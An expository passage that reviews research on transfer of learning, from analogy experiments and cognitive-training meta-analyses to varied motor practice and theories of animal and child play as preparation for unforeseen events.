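People transferred bad ideas too. In one experiment they had to suggest their own ways to take the fortress, and many proposed sending small groups down one road in succession. Of these, 42 per cent later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Spreading the rays out would not help the patient, because it affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

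People notice the principle more easily when they have more than one example. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), some participants read two stories with the same solution, such as the fortress story and one about a large fire put out from several sides, and described how they were alike. They solved the tumour problem more often than people who had read only one story, both before and after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) explain that several examples can lead a person to form a general rule, or schema, which may be easier to apply to a new problem than the examples themselves.

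Surface similarity also helps. Three to seven days after students had discussed the tumour problem in a psychology class, Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, asked them how to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that, at full strength, would break the glass. Without any hint, 81 per cent proposed several weak lasers, against 10 per cent of students from classes that had not covered the tumour problem. A laser resembles a ray far more than an army does, and Holyoak and Koh think this reminded students of what they had learned. Once somebody has pointed out the connection, surface features matter less, and success depends on whether the same solution works in both cases.

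### Why studies disagree about far transfer

The fortress experiments suggest that people rarely transfer a solution without a hint, but the light-bulb experiment suggests that they usually do. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that researchers have disagreed for a century partly because they compare studies that differ in many ways at once. They list nine dimensions on which studies can differ, three of which concern what people transfer: whether they learned a procedure or a principle, whether the test measures speed, accuracy or choice of method, and how much they must remember for themselves. A hint reduces how much they must remember, because they no longer have to notice that an earlier story is relevant.

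The other six describe how much the test setting differs from the learning setting. They apply to the two experiments as follows.

| Setting | Fortress, then tumour | Tumour, then light bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | War to medicine | Medicine to laboratory repairs |
| Place | Same session | Classroom to laboratory |
| Time | Minutes | Three to seven days |
| Purpose | Memory exercise to problem solving | Coursework to problem solving |
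| Company | Small group throughout | Class to small group |
| Form | Written throughout | Textbook and discussion to written problem |

The light-bulb test was further from the learning in place and time, yet it produced much more transfer. Either experiment could count as far transfer, depending on which row one considers. The students had also studied the tumour problem with an illustrated explanation and a class discussion, so they may have understood it better than people who memorised a story.

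Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to calculate a single effect size for far transfer, because the dimensions of transfer can vary separately. However, the largest statistical reviews of the subject have calculated a single effect size.

### Does mental exercise improve general ability?

These reviews cover cognitive training, which means demanding mental activities that people take up to improve their abilities in general. Some programmes exercise working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds. Others teach chess or music, or have people play video games. The usual measure of benefit is

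effect size = (average score of trained group − average score of comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect size of 0.2 would be a gain of 3 points.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), and the size of the improvement depended on age group. The training had little or no effect on abilities such as reasoning and language (far transfer).

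Gobet and Sala's later review of the same evidence, *Cognitive training*, reports far-transfer effects of between 0.04 and 0.19 for the different kinds of programme. These figures include studies whose comparison group did nothing. People who attend a programme may try harder on the final test, or expect to do well on it, whatever the programme contains. An active control group, which spends the same time on some other activity, helps to separate this effect from that of the training. When Gobet and Sala used only studies with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effects fell to between −0.03 and 0.02. Even the highest of these would be a third of a point on the intelligence test. The evidence on chess is thinner because few studies have had an active control group, but those also suggest no far transfer.

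Individual studies can still find large gains by chance. The typical study had about 20 people per group, which Sala and colleagues calculate is too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group. Gobet and Sala also describe a textbook exercise that simulated 30 studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but the results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. The link also appeared more dependable in large organisations, although the program had assigned their sizes at random.

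In a 2019 paper, 48 supporters of cognitive training objected to pooling results across programmes. They argued that programmes differ in what they train and so should have different effects, which an average could hide. Gobet and Sala reply that this is a hypothesis and that the data count against it, because the results vary hardly more than they would by chance. This is a good answer for the programmes in their review, but most of those were fairly short, so it does not settle what ten years of music lessons might do.

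The dispute over music is also about what counts as transfer. *Near and far transfer*, a reply to an earlier meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, reanalysed their data and found a statistically significant benefit from musical training. It argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups, which would make music look less effective. Even if that is right, musical training may improve skills close to music rather than thinking in general.

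Results from older people are similar to the pooled results. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults*, another meta-analysis, reports small but lasting gains on working-memory tasks and a very small, uncertain effect on reasoning. Some researchers blame the exercises. *Training Executive Functions to Improve Academic Achievement* recommends practising skills such as planning in the real situations where people will need them, and under varied conditions, instead of on tasks psychologists invented for research. This may well work better, but partly because the practice would be closer to the eventual use, so the transfer would be nearer.

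### Practising a movement in several versions

Movement research provides a clearer test of varied practice because researchers can control exactly how much the test differs from the training. In 1975 Richard Schmidt proposed that people have one general programme for throwing, rather than separate commands for every throw, and adjust settings such as force to suit the occasion. In his account, they learn more from each throw about how the starting conditions, the settings and the result are related. He called the rule they form a schema.

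Suppose a child finds that a force of 4 (in arbitrary units) sends a beanbag two feet and a force of 8 sends it four feet. The child can guess that three feet needs a force of about 6. A child who has only thrown three feet has little basis for choosing the force for another distance. The theory therefore predicts that varied practice will help with new versions of the same type of movement but not with other types, so throwing beanbags should not improve handwriting.

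Kerr and Booth's 1978 experiment is the best-known evidence for this. One group of eight-year-olds practised throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, while another practised at two and four feet. When both groups were tested at three feet, the second was more accurate, although it had never practised at that distance. This result is stronger than the theory requires. Learning a good rule could explain why the second group coped with three feet, but it doesn't so easily explain why that group beat children who had practised only at that distance.

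The benefit of varied practice has not proved dependable. In 2018 Willey and Liu had adults practise throwing from either seven feet or both five and nine feet, all within an hour. The varied group was no better at seven feet, and not reliably better at eleven, a distance neither group had practised. Its slight lead at eleven feet could have come from practising at nine, which was closer to eleven than the other group's seven. Longer practice might produce a different result, and children may gain more from variety because they have less experience of throwing.

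### Mixing tasks during practice

People can also practise the same tasks in a different order. A tennis player could hit 20 serves, then 20 forehands, then 20 backhands, or mix the 60 strokes at random. Mixing makes practice harder because each stroke disrupts preparation for the next, which psychologists call contextual interference.

Shea and Morgan showed in 1979 that making practice harder can improve later performance. They taught students three sequences for knocking down small wooden barriers as fast as possible. Students who finished all their attempts at one sequence before starting the next were faster during practice, but those who practised the sequences in random order did better in tests ten minutes and ten days later, and also on new sequences. The difference was largest when the test itself mixed the sequences, probably because only the random-order group had practised switching.

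There are two main explanations for why switching between tasks during practice can help people in a later test. Switching may lead people to compare the tasks and so learn what distinguishes each. Or they may partly forget one task while doing another and have to work it out again, as they will in the test. On either explanation, fast improvement during practice can be a bad sign. The National Academies similarly distinguishes performing well in training from having learned enough for the job, where the noise, the stress or the range of situations may be different.

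The benefit of mixed practice is weaker outside the laboratory. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Brady found an average effect size of about 0.57 in basic laboratory research but about 0.19 in applied studies. Ammar and colleagues pooled studies of sports practice in 2023 and found no dependable advantage. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Czyż and colleagues found that mixing helped people retain skills, more clearly in the laboratory than elsewhere. A tennis serve takes far longer to learn than a sequence of barriers, and a beginner who keeps switching may never get the basic movement right. Coaches therefore can't assume that mixed practice will work better.

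### Preparing for a demand nobody can name

A coach who knows that the children will be tested at three feet can safely have them practise at that distance, perhaps with others mixed in. If the test could be at any distance from two to six feet, spreading practice over that range makes sense even if Schmidt's theory is wrong, because some of the practice will be close to the test distance. But if the coach does not know whether the test will involve throwing, no choice of distances will help.

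Learning a principle is a more promising way to prepare for unforeseen tasks than strengthening a general capacity, such as memory or attention, that any task would draw on. Someone who understands how to combine weak forces can apply the idea to a fortress, a tumour or a light bulb without knowing in advance which it will be. The idea doesn't help with a problem that has a different structure. The studies with active control groups give little reason to expect that trying to strengthen a general capacity works.

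Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants could use a solution they had learned from an earlier story, but many did so only after the experimenter told them the story was relevant. People facing an unforeseen task have no one to tell them this. Teachers who want to prepare people for such tasks might therefore have them practice deciding which of the things they know applies. Exercises that all use the current chapter's method don't provide this practice.

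First attempts may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz propose judging earlier learning by how well it prepares people to learn something new. The school superintendents described in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* similarly wanted pupils to be able to keep learning after they left school. A person who knows Latin cannot hold a conversation in Romanian on the first day, but will probably learn the language sooner than someone who does not. Many of the words are related, so this is still transfer through shared elements, but a test on the first day would miss it. The advantage is useful only if there is time to learn and mistakes do little harm, as in a classroom or in play but often not in an emergency.

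## Play as preparation for the unexpected

Young mammals chase, wrestle and pounce without gaining food, a mate or territory. Most biologists define play as repeated behaviour that is rewarding in itself, differs from the serious behaviour it resembles, and happens mostly when an animal is relaxed. Play can be dangerous. Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), by the zoologist Lynda Sharpe, describes two pups that were playing at the foot of a dune, a long run from their burrow, when an eagle appeared. Play also uses energy that could go into growth, and pups that outgrow their siblings are more likely to breed.

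Biologists therefore expect play to have benefits that outweigh these disadvantages, and many think it prepares the young for adult life. They disagree about whether it prepares them for particular tasks or for events they could not have foreseen from experience. If the second view is right, play already gives young animals what developers of artificial environments are trying to provide, which is training that helps with unforeseen tasks.

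### Rehearsing adult skills

The best-known account of play as rehearsal comes from Groos, in *The Play of Animals*, published in English in 1898. A young tiger may inherit an urge to creep up on prey and leap, but without practice it would miss, and starve once its parents stopped feeding it. Groos thought that an instinct perfect from the start would leave no room for intelligence. He argued that natural selection instead favours instincts that appear early and unfinished, so that the young can complete them through play. He even suggested that animals have a period of youth in order to play.

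If play is practice for adult behaviour, animals that play-fight more should later fight better, and play should resemble the adult behaviour of the species. Play clearly does resemble it, since lion cubs stalk and antelope fawns gallop. However, the resemblance is weak evidence that play helps, because an instinct that appears early would look like the adult behaviour even if practising it achieved nothing.

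### Losing control on purpose

*Mammalian Play* (Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff, 2001) proposes that play trains animals for sudden loss of control, such as slipping or being knocked over. Animals would learn a wider range of movements for recovering and become better able to cope emotionally with the shock. To get this training, they put themselves at a disadvantage, which biologists call self-handicapping. They may move in exaggerated, unstable ways or let a weaker partner get on top. Young Siberian ibex, for example, prefer to play on slopes, where they risk a worse fall than on flat ground. *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (Pellis, 2014) adds that play lets young animals experience unpredictable events in a rewarding setting.

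An animal that lets its play partner pin it down gets more practice at getting up than at winning. The theory therefore predicts that playful animals will recover faster from a fall or a fright, even if they fight no better. It also suggests that self-handicapping of this kind should be more common where accidents are more frequent. Developers who randomise the friction in a simulator are similarly trying to prepare a system for the unexpected, although they must decide in advance what to vary.

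The theory is harder to test than Groos's because an experimenter has to choose a particular surprise, and an animal that copes with a tilting floor may still panic at a loud noise.

### Curiosity and invented goals

Other researchers explain play as a form of exploration. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which animals play to reduce their uncertainty about their bodies, their companions and the objects around them. An animal that recognises an object may still have to find out what it can do with it. This account implies that animals will play most where they can still learn something, and lose interest once they can predict the results. Sharpe notes that new objects, new partners and unfamiliar ground such as mud or snow stimulate play. This fits the exploration account, but it would also fit the idea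 that play is training for the unexpected.

A child who hops home without stepping on any cracks already knows the way and learns little about the pavement, so uncertainty does not easily explain the game. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz suggested in 2020 that children at play invent goals and accept unnecessary difficulty in reaching them, and that this may help them think of new ideas and plans. On their account, an invented goal can be useful even if the child never needs to achieve it again. A test would therefore have to look for better planning on new problems, since better hopping would show only that the child had practised.

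Another possibility is that play helps because it is enjoyable. According to a theory from human psychology, positive emotions lead people to consider a wider range of actions. If this explains the benefit, other pleasant experiences should work as well as play, and the falls and reversals would be incidental.

### Does play fighting make better fighters?

Meerkats offer a good test of Groos's theory because dominant animals do most of the breeding, so skill in serious fights matters a great deal. In *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) studied a wild population in the Kalahari and found that play fighting did not improve later fighting. Animals that won the dominant position had played no more often as youngsters than the littermates they defeated, and had been no more successful at it. This comparison covered 76 meerkats over six years.

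Sharpe also tested whether play strengthens social bonds, using 45 pups from eight litters. Pups that played more were no less aggressive and no more helpful to the group. One pup, Mimi, played twice as much as her littermate Elf but started just as many fights over food.

Sharpe found that more playful meerkat pups were no more successful at fighting. This is stronger evidence than a missing correlation would usually be, because meerkats play more when they have more to eat, and larger pups are more likely to become dominant. Good feeding could therefore have made playful pups more successful even if play taught them nothing. But all young meerkats play, so a small amount may be enough and any more may add nothing. Sharpe concludes that play is unlikely to improve fighting in any mammal, which is a lot to infer from one species. Her study also did not measure how well meerkats recover from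 accidents, so it is stronger evidence against play as rehearsal for fighting than against play as training for the unexpected.

Studies of other species have given mixed results. In yellow-bellied marmots, animals that dominated their playmates tended to rank higher later, possibly because strong animals win both kinds of contest. In pigs, females that had play-fought more before weaning won more contests afterwards, while males that had done so won fewer.

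Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, tested the idea that play might teach pigs to judge an opponent's strength and so avoid fights they would lose. They counted play fights among 263 piglets from 24 litters, half of which could also mix with a neighbouring litter. At eight weeks they staged contests between unfamiliar pigs, then compared 19 pairs in which both pigs had played more than the median with 19 pairs in which both had played less. The playful pigs averaged 41 recorded play fights and the others 13.

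The researchers inferred each group's strategy from how taxing the contests were, which they measured by duration, scratches and changes in blood sugar and lactate. If each pig fights until it reaches its own limit, heavier losers hold out longer and contests are more taxing. If the pigs also judge each other, a loser should give up sooner against a heavier winner, so contests should be less taxing as the winner's weight rises.

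In a study by Weller and colleagues, playful pigs fought to their own limits, although the researchers had expected them to judge their opponents. Less playful pigs did neither. The researchers suggest that play gives pigs an accurate sense of their own strength, as they had also predicted. However, they grouped the pigs by how playful they already were, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result.

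### Keeping rats from playing

An experiment that prevented play and changed nothing else could settle more than these comparisons can. Sharpe doubts that anyone can do this, because stopping young mammals from playing disrupts the rest of their lives. Researchers usually stop young rats from playing by housing them alone, which also deprives them of touch, warmth and company.

St John Wallis and colleagues describe two experiments that compared rats raised alone with other rats on a reversal task. In this task, an animal learns which choice brings a reward, and then the experimenter changes the rule. The rats raised alone adjusted less flexibly in both experiments. In one, they tended to repeat earlier choices, while the other rats based their choices on the results of each attempt.

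In that experiment, another group of isolated rats had an hour of social play each day and recovered part of the lost flexibility. This makes it less likely that living alone explains the whole effect, but the hour of play also gave the rats company. A better comparison would give other isolated rats an hour each day with a companion that does not play.

Isolation had also weakened inhibitory signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps an animal stop doing something that no longer works. The daily hour of play did not restore these signals. They may depend on company in general rather than on play, or an hour may be too short. The partly recovered rats must therefore have regained some flexibility through another mechanism.

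The reversal task tests how a rat adapts to a changed rule, which comes closer to a new task than most play research does. But it involves no fall, fright or other loss of control, so it does not directly test the benefits that Špinka and colleagues proposed.

### Playing in the rain

Barrett, Campera and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Business*, compared rehearsal and training for the unexpected as explanations for play in wild Javan slow lorises. These small nocturnal primates have a venomous bite, which they use in fights with one another. The researchers expected young lorises to play mainly with siblings, who are closest to them in age, if play was rehearsal, and to choose older, stronger partners and play in riskier conditions if it was training for the unexpected.

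Between 2012 and 2020 the team recorded 663 bouts of play and identified the partners in 655. Young lorises played with the adult male in 224 of these and with their mother in 185, so 62 per cent were with adults. Another 185 were with a single sibling. The lorises also played more in rain, when branches are slippery, and under a bright moon, when predators can see them more easily.

The percentages for play partners are weaker evidence than they seem. Lorises live in small families with two adults and sometimes only one young animal, so many may have had little choice of partner. Moonlight could also make play easier by helping the lorises see the branches. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say definitively that play prepares lorises for venomous fights. Their study is correlational, and they did not test whether lorises that played in the rain later fell less often or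 coped better with an attack.

The lorises usually played while hanging by their feet, in the posture adults use to deliver venom, and aimed most of their bites at the head and neck, as adults do. The researchers had expected this similarity under both theories, so it does not favor either one.

### Pretend play and flexibility in children

Experimenters can ask children to play, which avoids the problem of isolation but introduces others. In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed the evidence that pretend play helps children develop and considered three possibilities: that it is essential, that it is one of several activities with the same benefit, or that it merely accompanies something else that helps, such as attention from an adult. They concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims that pretend play causes development. In some studies, the experimenters knew which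 children had played and could have influenced the results.

St John Wallis and colleagues describe three trials with more favourable results. One used eight weeks of pretend play, another seven weeks of role play led by both adults and children, and the third a single nine-minute session of physical play. All three improved cognitive flexibility, which includes the ability to switch from one rule to another. In a typical test, a child sorts cards by colour and then sorts the same cards by shape.

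These trials are better evidence than studies that only observe how much children play. One such study found that six- and seven-year-olds who led others in play, or followed other children's rules, switched between card-sorting rules more easily. But this may be because flexible children find it easier to play with others.

The nine-minute trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that play slowly prepares children for adult life. Nine minutes of exercise might make a child more alert for the next test without teaching anything lasting. For the longer programmes, as for cognitive training, the important comparison is with an active control group, in this case children who do another enjoyable activity with an equally attentive adult.

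### When play is worth its cost

*The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) explains why an animal would play even if it learns more from foraging and also gets food from it. The paper uses a mathematical model of a young mammal's spare time, which runs for 200 steps from the age at which the animal can move about freely to sexual maturity. At each step the animal forages, plays or rests. It succeeds if it is alive at the end with at least 150 units of energy.

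In the first version, practice helps the animal avoid predators while foraging. Its ability starts at 0 and can rise to 100. The default values for one step are:

| Activity | Energy used | Energy found | Risk of death | Chance of gaining a point of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 | 5, with a 70% chance | 0.5% at ability 0, falling to 0.02% at ability 100 | 80% |
| Play | 3 | None | 0.02% | 50% |
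| Rest | 1 | None | 0.01% | 0% |

For the first 50 steps, a parent also provides 3 units of energy with a 70 per cent chance each time. Mallpress and Špinka find the best choice by working backwards from the last step:

value of an activity = chance of surviving it × average value of the situations it can lead to

A rough calculation from the average gains shows how play can improve survival. An animal that starts with 100 units and rests until weaning will have about 155. To finish with 150, it must then forage for about 58 of the remaining 150 steps, and its overall chance of dying is about 21 per cent. If it plays until weaning instead, it will have only 55 units and must forage for about 98 steps. But it will start foraging with an ability of 25, so it avoids the more dangerous steps of a beginner, and its overall chance of dying is about 19 per cent.

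In the full model, animals that start with 100 units spend all their spare time playing until weaning, after which play declines steeply. With the other values unchanged, play takes up a noticeable share of the animal's time only if foraging is at least six times as dangerous for a beginner as playing.

The second version represents a predator whose practice improves its hunting. Play is worthwhile only if beginners catch prey in no more than about a tenth of attempts and the parents provide enough food. In the third, practice improves the chance of reproducing. When foraging provides no such practice, play is worthwhile under almost any conditions, because it is the only way to learn. When foraging provides better practice than play, animals still play once they have built up their energy, because playing is safer than foraging. But play becomes very rare in this case if energy above the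 required amount also helps them reproduce.

### Why not just practise?

The model shows that safe, inefficient practice can be worthwhile, but it isn't specific to play. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that the middle row of the table could equally describe a drill. They quote the zoologist Caroline Loizos's objection that "there is no reason why the animal should not just practise". A young cat could repeat the most effective pounce in the same safe place, and would presumably master it sooner than by playing with its siblings.

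Safety explains why an animal does not learn entirely by performing the real task, but not why it plays instead of repeating set drills. Whether play is safe also needs checking for each species. The model assumes that animals play only at the safest times, which is wrong for slow lorises if they do play more when branches are slippery and predators can see them.

Mallpress and Špinka speculate that play might be better than a drill for three reasons. Prey resists and the ground is uneven, so a single perfect movement may rarely work. Varied play may also train several abilities at once, such as balance, reaction time and quick decisions. Finally, play may create rare problems that a drill would never include, preparing an animal for situations it has not met. The model includes none of these benefits. In people, varied practice at throwing has not consistently worked better than practice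 at one distance, so any advantage of variety needs to be tested separately in animals.

Such a test could give two groups of young animals equal time, food and company, but drill one group in a skill and let the other play freely. The experimenters would then test both groups on that skill and on a sudden event that neither had met. None of the studies described here made this comparison. "Training for the Unexpected" predicts that the drilled animals would do better on the first test and the playful ones on the second. If the drilled animals did better on both, play would need a different explanation. Sharpe found no benefit from play to meerkats' fighting or social bonds, and thinks play's most likely function is to promote the growth of the cerebral cortex.
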